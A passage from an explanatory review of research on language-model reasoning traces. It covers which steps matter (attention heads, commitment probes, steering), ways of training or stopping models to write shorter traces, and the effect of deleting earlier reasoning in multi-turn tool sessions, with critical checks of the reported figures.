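4. Average the kurtosis over all traces. The heads with the highest values are the receiver heads.

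The formula for kurtosis is

kurtosis = mean[(x − μ)⁴] / σ⁴

where the x values are the sentence scores, μ is their mean and σ is their standard deviation. If a head gives all its attention to one of ten sentences, the kurtosis is about 8.1. If it divides its attention equally among five and ignores the other five, the kurtosis is 1.

Heads that scored highly on half of the problems also tended to score highly on the other half (correlation 0.67). The top 16 heads usually focused on the same sentences (average correlation 0.60). But randomly chosen heads also agreed fairly well (0.45), so this agreement is only partly specific to receiver heads.

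These heads attended most to sentences that planned, expressed uncertainty or checked earlier work, and little to calculations. Plans and expressions of uncertainty also ranked high in the resampling results, but self-checks had relatively little effect on the final answer.

Within individual traces, the link between attention and importance was weak. A sentence's receiver-head score had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling, and 0.19 with its effect under masking. Position also affects the scores. Just after an early sentence, there are few other sentences to attend to, while a late sentence is closer to all the text that follows it. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign that this invalidated their results, but they did little to correct for it.

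These findings are all correlational. To test for a causal effect, the researchers switched off heads while the model solved 32 MATH problems. Switching off 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy from 64.1% to 27.7%, while switching off 512 other heads, matched by layer as far as possible, lowered it to 37.3%. With 256 heads, accuracy fell to 48.8% and 52.7% respectively, and with 128 there was no significant loss in either case.

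The experiment provides causal evidence that receiver heads matter somewhat more than other heads for solving problems. It doesn't show that the sentences receiver heads attend to are important, because disabling a head removes everything it does. The difference was clear only when the researchers disabled more than a quarter of the model's heads.

### Probes for the commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues trained probes to find the commitment boundary without forcing an answer after every sentence. Their probe takes the hidden state at the end of each sentence, combines it with those of recent sentences, and chooses one of three labels: no answer yet, a tentative answer, or the final answer. The training labels came from forced answers.

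The researchers trained the probes on MATH-500 and counted a probe as firing when it output "final answer" for two sentences in a row. They then tested the probes on other MATH-500 traces and on three benchmarks not used in training: AIME 2025, ZebraLogic and GPQA-Diamond.

| Model | Benchmark | Boundary detected | Fired early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | MATH-500 | 92% | 6% | 0% |
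| gpt-oss-20b | Other three | 69–97% | 3–20% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Other three | 78–98% | 0–21% | 0–2% |
| gemma-4-26B | MATH-500 | 62% | 16% | 25% |
| gemma-4-26B | Other three | 98–99% | 0% | 1–2% |

The gemma result on MATH-500 is much weaker than the rest, which is odd because the probe was trained on that benchmark and did better on unfamiliar ones. The three figures add up to 103%, so they can't all be shares of the same set of traces. Elsewhere the paper gives 95%, 5% and 0% for the best gemma probe on MATH-500, which doesn't match the weaker result. We should treat the gemma figures with caution until someone repeats the test.

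The probes were also less precise than their high detection rates suggest. On MATH-500, they fired at the boundary sentence in only 4–27% of traces. The median delay ranged from 9% of the trace for gpt-oss-20b to 30% for gemma. When the goal is to stop the model, an early signal is a more serious mistake than a late one because the answer may still change.

This evidence is correlational. The probes show that hidden states contain information about whether the answer has settled, but not that the model uses it. They are also trained on forced answers, so they share that method's limits. Some of what the probes detect may already be plain in the text, since a sentence such as "so 19 bits" is good evidence that the model has an answer. To show that the activations add information beyond the text, researchers would need to compare the probe with a classifier trained on the same sentences.

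A probe for the boundary also estimates whether an answer is already available, which is a different task from the one the critics faced. A sentence that chooses a successful method can matter long before an answer is available.

### Steering a model to use or ignore a step

Zhao and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence by changing the hidden states of a step. They collected steps with high True-Thinking Scores, which had large effects on the answer, and steps with scores near zero. At one layer of the model, they averaged the hidden states of each group and took the difference:

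v = mean(h for high-scoring steps) − mean(h for low-scoring steps)

Here h is the hidden state at the last token of a step, and v is a direction in the space of hidden states. The researchers added or subtracted v at every token of a chosen step, then asked for the answer. They used two tests, both with steps whose numbers they had altered:

- **Engagement:** The model answers correctly despite the altered step. The researchers add v, and count how often the answer becomes wrong. A change suggests that the model has started to use the altered numbers.
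- **Disengagement:** The altered step has misled the model. The researchers subtract v, and count how often the answer becomes correct. A change suggests that the model has stopped using the step.

For comparison, they repeated both tests with random directions of the same size. The table shows the results on MATH, using directions they found on AMC problems. Each figure is for the layer where that method worked best.

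| Model family | Engagement, v | Engagement, random | Disengagement, v | Disengagement, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 49.8% | 2.0% | 69.2% | 30.2% |
| Llama | 14.0% | 5.0% | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| Nemotron | 59.5% | 21.5% | 56.3% | 44.6% |

The direction had a large effect on the Qwen model in both tests and a much smaller one on Llama. Random directions also corrected many answers in the disengagement test, so some of the mistakes must have been fragile enough that almost any disturbance would remove them. The engagement test is therefore better evidence.

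Even that test doesn't settle whether the model used the altered step, because it counts a change to any wrong answer. If the step says 5 × 4 = 21, an answer calculated from 21 would show that the model had used it, but an unrelated wrong answer might mean only that steering had disrupted its reasoning. The low rates for random directions make general disruption less likely, but they don't rule out disruption specific to v.

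As expected, adding v increased attention to the step by 193% on average, and subtracting it reduced attention by 32.3%. In some cases, a model had written a correct self-check but followed earlier errors instead. Adding v to the self-check changed how the model processed it but not its words, and corrected the answer in about 51% of these cases at the best layer.

This is causal evidence that a model's internal state can determine whether it uses a written step. Zhao and colleagues call it an existence proof and don't claim to have found the best direction. The experiment also doesn't show that models normally decide which steps to use by shifting their activations along this direction, because an intervention can control a process without copying how it usually works.

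### What a reader can infer from a decisive sentence

A reader can tell from a decisive-sounding sentence what role it plays in the written argument. The check on point A and the lines after it show that the model flagged a particular coordinate as possibly wrong, found a sign error and corrected it. The reader can verify the correction, and can treat expressed confidence or doubt as weak evidence about whether the step is right.

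A reader can't tell from the wording of a sentence that catches an error whether the answer depended on it. The model might have found the same error a few lines later, or reached the answer by another method. In correct solutions, even the trained critics were wrong about at least 70% of the steps they rated most important, so a reader who relies on tone should expect to be wrong often. A reader may also overlook an important step, because a dull calculation may be the one this model usually gets wrong.

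Testing a single sentence directly is practical. With 50 rollouts from just before the check on point A and 50 from just after it, a change from 52% to 94% would be easy to see. Activations may eventually help people choose which sentences to test, but receiver heads are only weakly related to importance, and the commitment probes detect something else. For now, it is reasonable to start with sentences that sound decisive and use rollouts to determine whether they mattered.

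## Whether models can be made to write only the steps they need

If most of the steps in a trace are unnecessary, a model that leaves them out should do just as well on new problems. Deleting steps from a finished trace can't test this, because researchers choose the deletions after they know the answer.

In the nine-step example, steps 7 and 8 are enough to derive the answer, so someone with the finished trace could cut the rest. This would save no computing time on that problem, since the model has already written all nine steps. Stopping the model after step 6 would save three steps, but a program would have to recognise that the 19 in step 6 is final and the 20 in step 3 is not. A model trained to write less would have to skip the failed first attempt and start with step 7.

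### Stopping at the commitment boundary

Scalena and colleagues used their probes for the commitment boundary to stop traces early. When a probe outputs "final answer" for a set number of sentences in a row, a program ends the trace and makes the model answer.

The paper's abstract reports a token saving of up to 55%. This is the highest median saving for any model on any benchmark, which gemma-4-26B reached on MATH-500 and Qwen3-14B on another benchmark. The accuracy figures in the main text seem to come from gpt-oss-20b, whose median saving was at most 35%.

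On MATH-500, stopping this model at the first signal saved 39% of the tokens on average but lowered accuracy from 80% to about 71%. Waiting for five signals in a row saved 26% and lowered accuracy to about 78%. The worst result was on the ZebraLogic puzzles, where accuracy fell from 97% to 86% for a saving of only 6%. The researchers warn that stopping even a small share of traces too soon may be unacceptable in medical or legal work.

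Simple rules based on the text can do much worse. Zhai and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's traces as soon as two steps in a row mentioned the same final number. The traces became 68% shorter, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 72.5% to 32.5%, because R1 often repeats an intermediate value before it finishes the calculation.

### Training on pruned traces

Zhao and colleagues removed the half of the steps with the lowest True-Thinking Scores from 300 traces on MATH problems, then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on what was left. They compared this method with TokenSkip, which uses traces that a text-compression model has pruned, and ST-ICL, which uses concise traces that the model writes after seeing concise examples.

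| Training | MATH accuracy | MATH tokens | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 732 | 76% | 349 |
| Low-scoring steps removed | 88% | 488 | 87% | 279 |
| TokenSkip | 84% | 686 | 76% | 308 |
| ST-ICL | 79% | 496 | 79% | 324 |

This training shortened reasoning by one third on MATH, from 732 tokens to 488, and by 20% on GSM8K. The abstract reports a 66% reduction, and the main text repeats that figure for MATH, but 66% appears to be the share of tokens that remained.

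The MATH result is still modest evidence that a model can be trained to write fewer unneeded steps, since it wrote a third less on new problems and was equally accurate. The GSM8K gain is harder to interpret because 76% on grade-school problems is surprisingly low for a model that gets 88% on MATH. The training may have fixed something other than the reasoning, such as the format of the answers.

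Li, Cao and colleagues found that accuracy dropped sharply when they deleted two thirds of the steps from their training traces. Zhao and colleagues got a better result. They deleted fewer steps and chose them by their effect on the answer, and either difference could explain why their result was better.

### Penalising text after the first correct answer

Reinforcement learning can also discourage length directly. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) compares three ways to do this: a hard limit on length, a target length for each question, and a penalty based on length relative to the model's other responses. Its main finding for people who rely on traces for oversight is that such training does not always make the traces less faithful or harder to monitor.

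Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct, Concise and Complete*, penalise only what follows the first correct answer. If L is the number of tokens in a response and L_first is the number up to the first correct answer, the reward is

reward = correctness − (L − L_first) / L

The penalty applies only when the final answer is correct. In the nine-step example, the first correct answer comes in step 6. If all the steps were equally long, the penalty would be 3/9, or about 0.33. The wrong 20 in step 3 and its correction add nothing to the penalty, but the independent check in steps 7 and 8 adds as much as repetition would.

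The researchers first trained the models on short examples. In the version that used traces without a closing summary, Qwen3-8B's responses became about 28% shorter across seven benchmarks, and its average accuracy fell from 69.9% to 68.7%. Qwen3-32B's responses became 40% shorter, and its average accuracy fell from 74.8% to 72.2%.

The researchers also cut the original Qwen3-8B's traces at the first correct answer, which requires the answer key. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the trained models were more accurate and used fewer tokens than these shortened traces. Training must therefore have shortened the work before the first correct answer as well as the checking after it. Under a truncation test, much of that earlier work would count as necessary, but a model may be able to learn to reach the same answer in fewer steps.

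Some of the lost text may have been useful. Rakotonirina and colleagues observed that the trained model was less likely to check its answer by a different method, and warned that this could affect performance.

### Minimal sufficient length

Bian, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TRiMS*, ask how short a correct trace can be. They sample many responses to one question and give each an effective length l_i. This is the number of tokens if the answer is correct, and 16,384 if it is wrong. The shortest correct length after k samples is

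L_k = min(L_{k−1}, l_k)

and the minimal sufficient length is the limit of L_k as k grows. Suppose the first response is correct and has 900 tokens, the second is wrong and has 400, and the third is correct and has 650. Then L_1 and L_2 are 900, and L_3 is 650. The limit exists because L_k never rises and can't go below zero.

A minimal core is a selection of steps from one trace, while the minimal sufficient length is the length of a whole trace that the model could have written. That trace only has to give a correct answer, so with unlimited sampling, a lucky guess after a few words could set this length if the sampling procedure allowed such a response. In practice, the researchers estimate the length from 512 samples, by which point the curves have largely levelled off.

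To bring a model closer to this length, the researchers reward only correct answers and cut off long responses. The model writes 16 responses to each question. If any is correct within 2,048 tokens, all 16 are limited to that length. Otherwise, the limit is 4,096. A response that doesn't reach an answer within the limit gets no reward. For Qwen3-4B, which writes longer traces, the researchers add a third limit of 8,192.

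| Model | Benchmark | Average tokens before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | MATH-500 | 4,619 → 836 | 82.3% → 83.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 12,303 → 2,197 | 29.2% → 29.8% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | MATH-500 | 3,683 → 712 | 91.0% → 91.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 10,689 → 1,531 | 51.7% → 49.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 5,022 → 662 | 91.6% → 91.0% |
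| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 11,933 → 1,714 | 57.9% → 53.5% |

Across five benchmarks, responses became 83–88% shorter. This is the best evidence that models don't need most of the text they usually write, at least in mathematics. On AIME 2024, the number of steps fell from 125 to 51, and uses of words such as "wait" and "alternatively" fell from 41 per trace to about 6. The shortened traces were still much longer than a bare solution.

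The paper reports average accuracy changes of +6.8%, +2.5% and −0.63%, all relative, for the three models in the order of the table. For the 7-billion-parameter model, +2.5% is one percentage point, mostly from Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems. The comparison may also make the trained models look better than they are. The original models had a limit of 16,384 tokens and averaged more than 10,000 on AIME, so the limit probably cut off some of their responses before they reached an answer.

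Bian and colleagues found no sign on AMC23 that training the model to write short traces left it with fewer ways to approach a problem. In 128 attempts per problem, the trained 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 95.3% of the problems at least once, compared with 93.8% for the original.

### Whether length-blind rewards make endless reasoning optimal

Zhai and colleagues argue that models write too much because the usual reward ignores length. In their theory, a problem needs K units of progress, and at each step the model tries to advance, idles or stops. Trying to advance adds one unit with a fixed probability, and idling adds nothing. The reward is 1 if the model has at least K units when it stops, and 0 otherwise. They prove that no policy, or rule for choosing among these actions, is optimal if its expected stopping time is finite.

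The proof takes any policy with a finite expected stopping time and changes it so that it never stops before it has K units. The changed policy always succeeds. According to the proof, the original policy must sometimes fail, because it makes a finite number of attempts and all of them could fail.

This proof is wrong because a policy that always succeeds can have a finite expected stopping time. Suppose K is 2, p is 1/2, and the model advances until it has two units and then stops. This policy always succeeds and needs four attempts on average (K/p in general), so no policy can earn more. The proof treats the number of attempts as independent of their results, but a model with access to its own progress continues until it succeeds.

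If a model can't tell whether it has made progress, one more attempt always improves its chances, so no finite number of attempts is best. Real models can partly tell, since they recognise some of their mistakes and miss others. A reward that ignores length neither penalises unnecessary text nor favours it. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (2026) points out that a correct answer earns the same reward after 2,000 tokens as after 50, so the model has no reason to stop promptly once it has solved the problem.

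*Anti-Length Shift* (2026) traces the redundancy to another possible cause, training that makes models produce reasoning words too readily, even on trivial questions.

The theory also assumes that progress is never lost. But in Bachmann and colleagues' measurements, the chance of success sometimes fell sharply partway through a correct trace. Such a fall could mean that the model lost progress, or only that a failed attempt used up part of a limited budget. Feng and colleagues' editing experiment is more direct evidence that progress can be lost, since removing an abandoned branch raised the success rate.

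In Zhai and colleagues' own data, long traces often fail. They sorted each model's MATH-500 responses into ten groups by length. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 93.3% in the third and fourth shortest groups but 44.4% in the longest. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's fell from 91.1% in the third shortest group to 24.4% in the longest, while Qwen3-30B-Thinking still scored 84.4% in its longest group. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that errors on questions about what people believe and intend were also concentrated among the longest responses, especially on the most complex benchmark. Hard questions can cause both length and errors, so neither result shows that stopping sooner would have helped.

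The theory assumes no limit on length, but every real system has one. Under a limit, a model that keeps reasoning may never give an answer, so even a reward for correctness alone can favor stopping. This happened in TRiMS, where tight limits shortened the traces by more than 80% even though the reward had no term for length. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the context window, the maximum amount of text a model can handle, keeps real traces finite. Their practical advice to add a length penalty or a token budget doesn't depend on the theorem.

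### Harder problems and unfamiliar tasks

Developers have begun to adjust the pressure for short responses to the difficulty of the question. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) describes a model for scientific work whose training encouraged shorter responses only on questions it had largely mastered. With this pressure, responses were much shorter, and rewards during training were similar to those without it.

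Other experiments suggest why difficulty matters. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) alternated training for accuracy with training for brevity. Responses to easy problems became short and stayed short, while responses to problems the model couldn't solve continued until they reached the length limit. The word "but", a sign of reconsidering, became rarer as the traces shrank and more common again as the model recovered accuracy. Some of the reconsidering that was lost may therefore have been useful, though the traces also grew in other ways during the recovery.

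Models trained with the method in *SmartThinker* (2026) tended to write more on harder problems but less on the hardest ones, where accuracy dropped. The paper interprets the shorter output on the hardest problems as avoiding wasted tokens, but a model that stopped too soon on problems it could have solved would show the same pattern.

In TRiMS, two of the three models lost accuracy on AIME 2024, their hardest of the five benchmarks after Minerva. But hard problems don't always need very long traces. *Anti-Length Shift* reports nearly the same AIME 2024 accuracy as leading methods for shortening traces, using a third as many tokens.

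The evidence on unfamiliar tasks is also mixed. Rakotonirina and colleagues trained only on mathematics. On the programming problems of LiveCodeBench, the original Qwen3-8B beat every shortened version they tested, though their own two versions lost less than two points. TRiMS raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects, from 63.7% to 72.9% with 73% fewer tokens. But models can often answer multiple-choice questions with little or no trace, so such a test may be a poor measure of how much shortening harms a model.

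### Traces in which every part helps

A model might be able to write a more direct trace even if it rarely does so by chance. Bachmann and colleagues searched for such traces by building them in chunks:

1. Sample several candidates for the next chunk.
2. Estimate each candidate's potential, or chance of leading to a correct answer.
3. Keep the candidate with the highest potential and repeat.

In the examples from AIME 2025, the potential rose much more steadily than in the model's ordinary traces, and most chunks contributed to the rise. The model could therefore produce a trace without long detours, but it took an external search to select one. The search uses the correct answer to measure the potential, and it takes a lot of compute. With 20 chunks, eight candidates per chunk and 128 rollouts per candidate, one question would require 20,480 rollouts.

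The search also doesn't find the shortest possible trace, because a necessary step can leave the potential unchanged, as in the multiplication example.

Their experiments on transfer show what a good start can save. They illustrate the idea with the identity

n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)²

You can find the square root of 28 × 29 × 30 × 31 + 1 by multiplying everything out, but it is quicker to use the identity n(n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3) + 1 = (n² + 3n + 1)². With n = 28, the square root is 784 + 84 + 1 = 869.

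As little as 20% of a stronger model's trace helped Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B. The two Qwen2.5 models have no long-reasoning training, and they received parts of the clean summaries that Qwen3-235B wrote after its long traces. A weaker model can therefore use the results of a search without reading all of it, much as minimal cores can help models from other families. But the stronger model had already done the search, and the weaker one still had to write the rest of the solution. Some of the gain may also come from traces that state the answer within the first fifth.

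### Deleting past traces from tool-using sessions

A step that isn't needed for one answer may still help with the next task. This matters in multi-turn sessions with tools, because requests that move between AI providers often arrive without the earlier reasoning. Li and colleagues measured the effect of losing it on up to 794 tasks of two to eight turns, leaving the current turn's reasoning in place.

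Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate fell the most, from 51.8% to 0.5%. R1-Distill-14B's rose the most, but only from 0.9% to 4.9%, so it still failed nearly all the tasks. Five of the eight models, including all three Qwen3 models, changed by at most 3.1 percentage points.

Deleting a model's earlier reasoning can increase the total computation it uses, even if its success rate stays steady. On one task, Qwen3-8B finished in six tool calls with its earlier reasoning and in 410 without it, because it had to work out the same plan again.

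Partial deletion didn't have a consistent effect either. Qwen3-32B succeeded on 53.0% to 56.5% of a smaller set of tasks, whether the researchers deleted none, some or all of its past reasoning. When they deleted only the reasoning from the first 40% of turns, Baichuan-M2-32B's success rate still fell to 14.7%. With the same partial deletion, R1-Distill-14B repeated the same tool call in 66.4% of sessions, compared with 22.7% when they deleted all its past reasoning.

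In these experiments, the models wrote full traces, which the researchers then deleted. A model trained to be brief might still write the notes that later turns need, or it might leave them out, because the training methods above reward only the answer to a single question. To find out, researchers would need to test such models on tasks with several turns.
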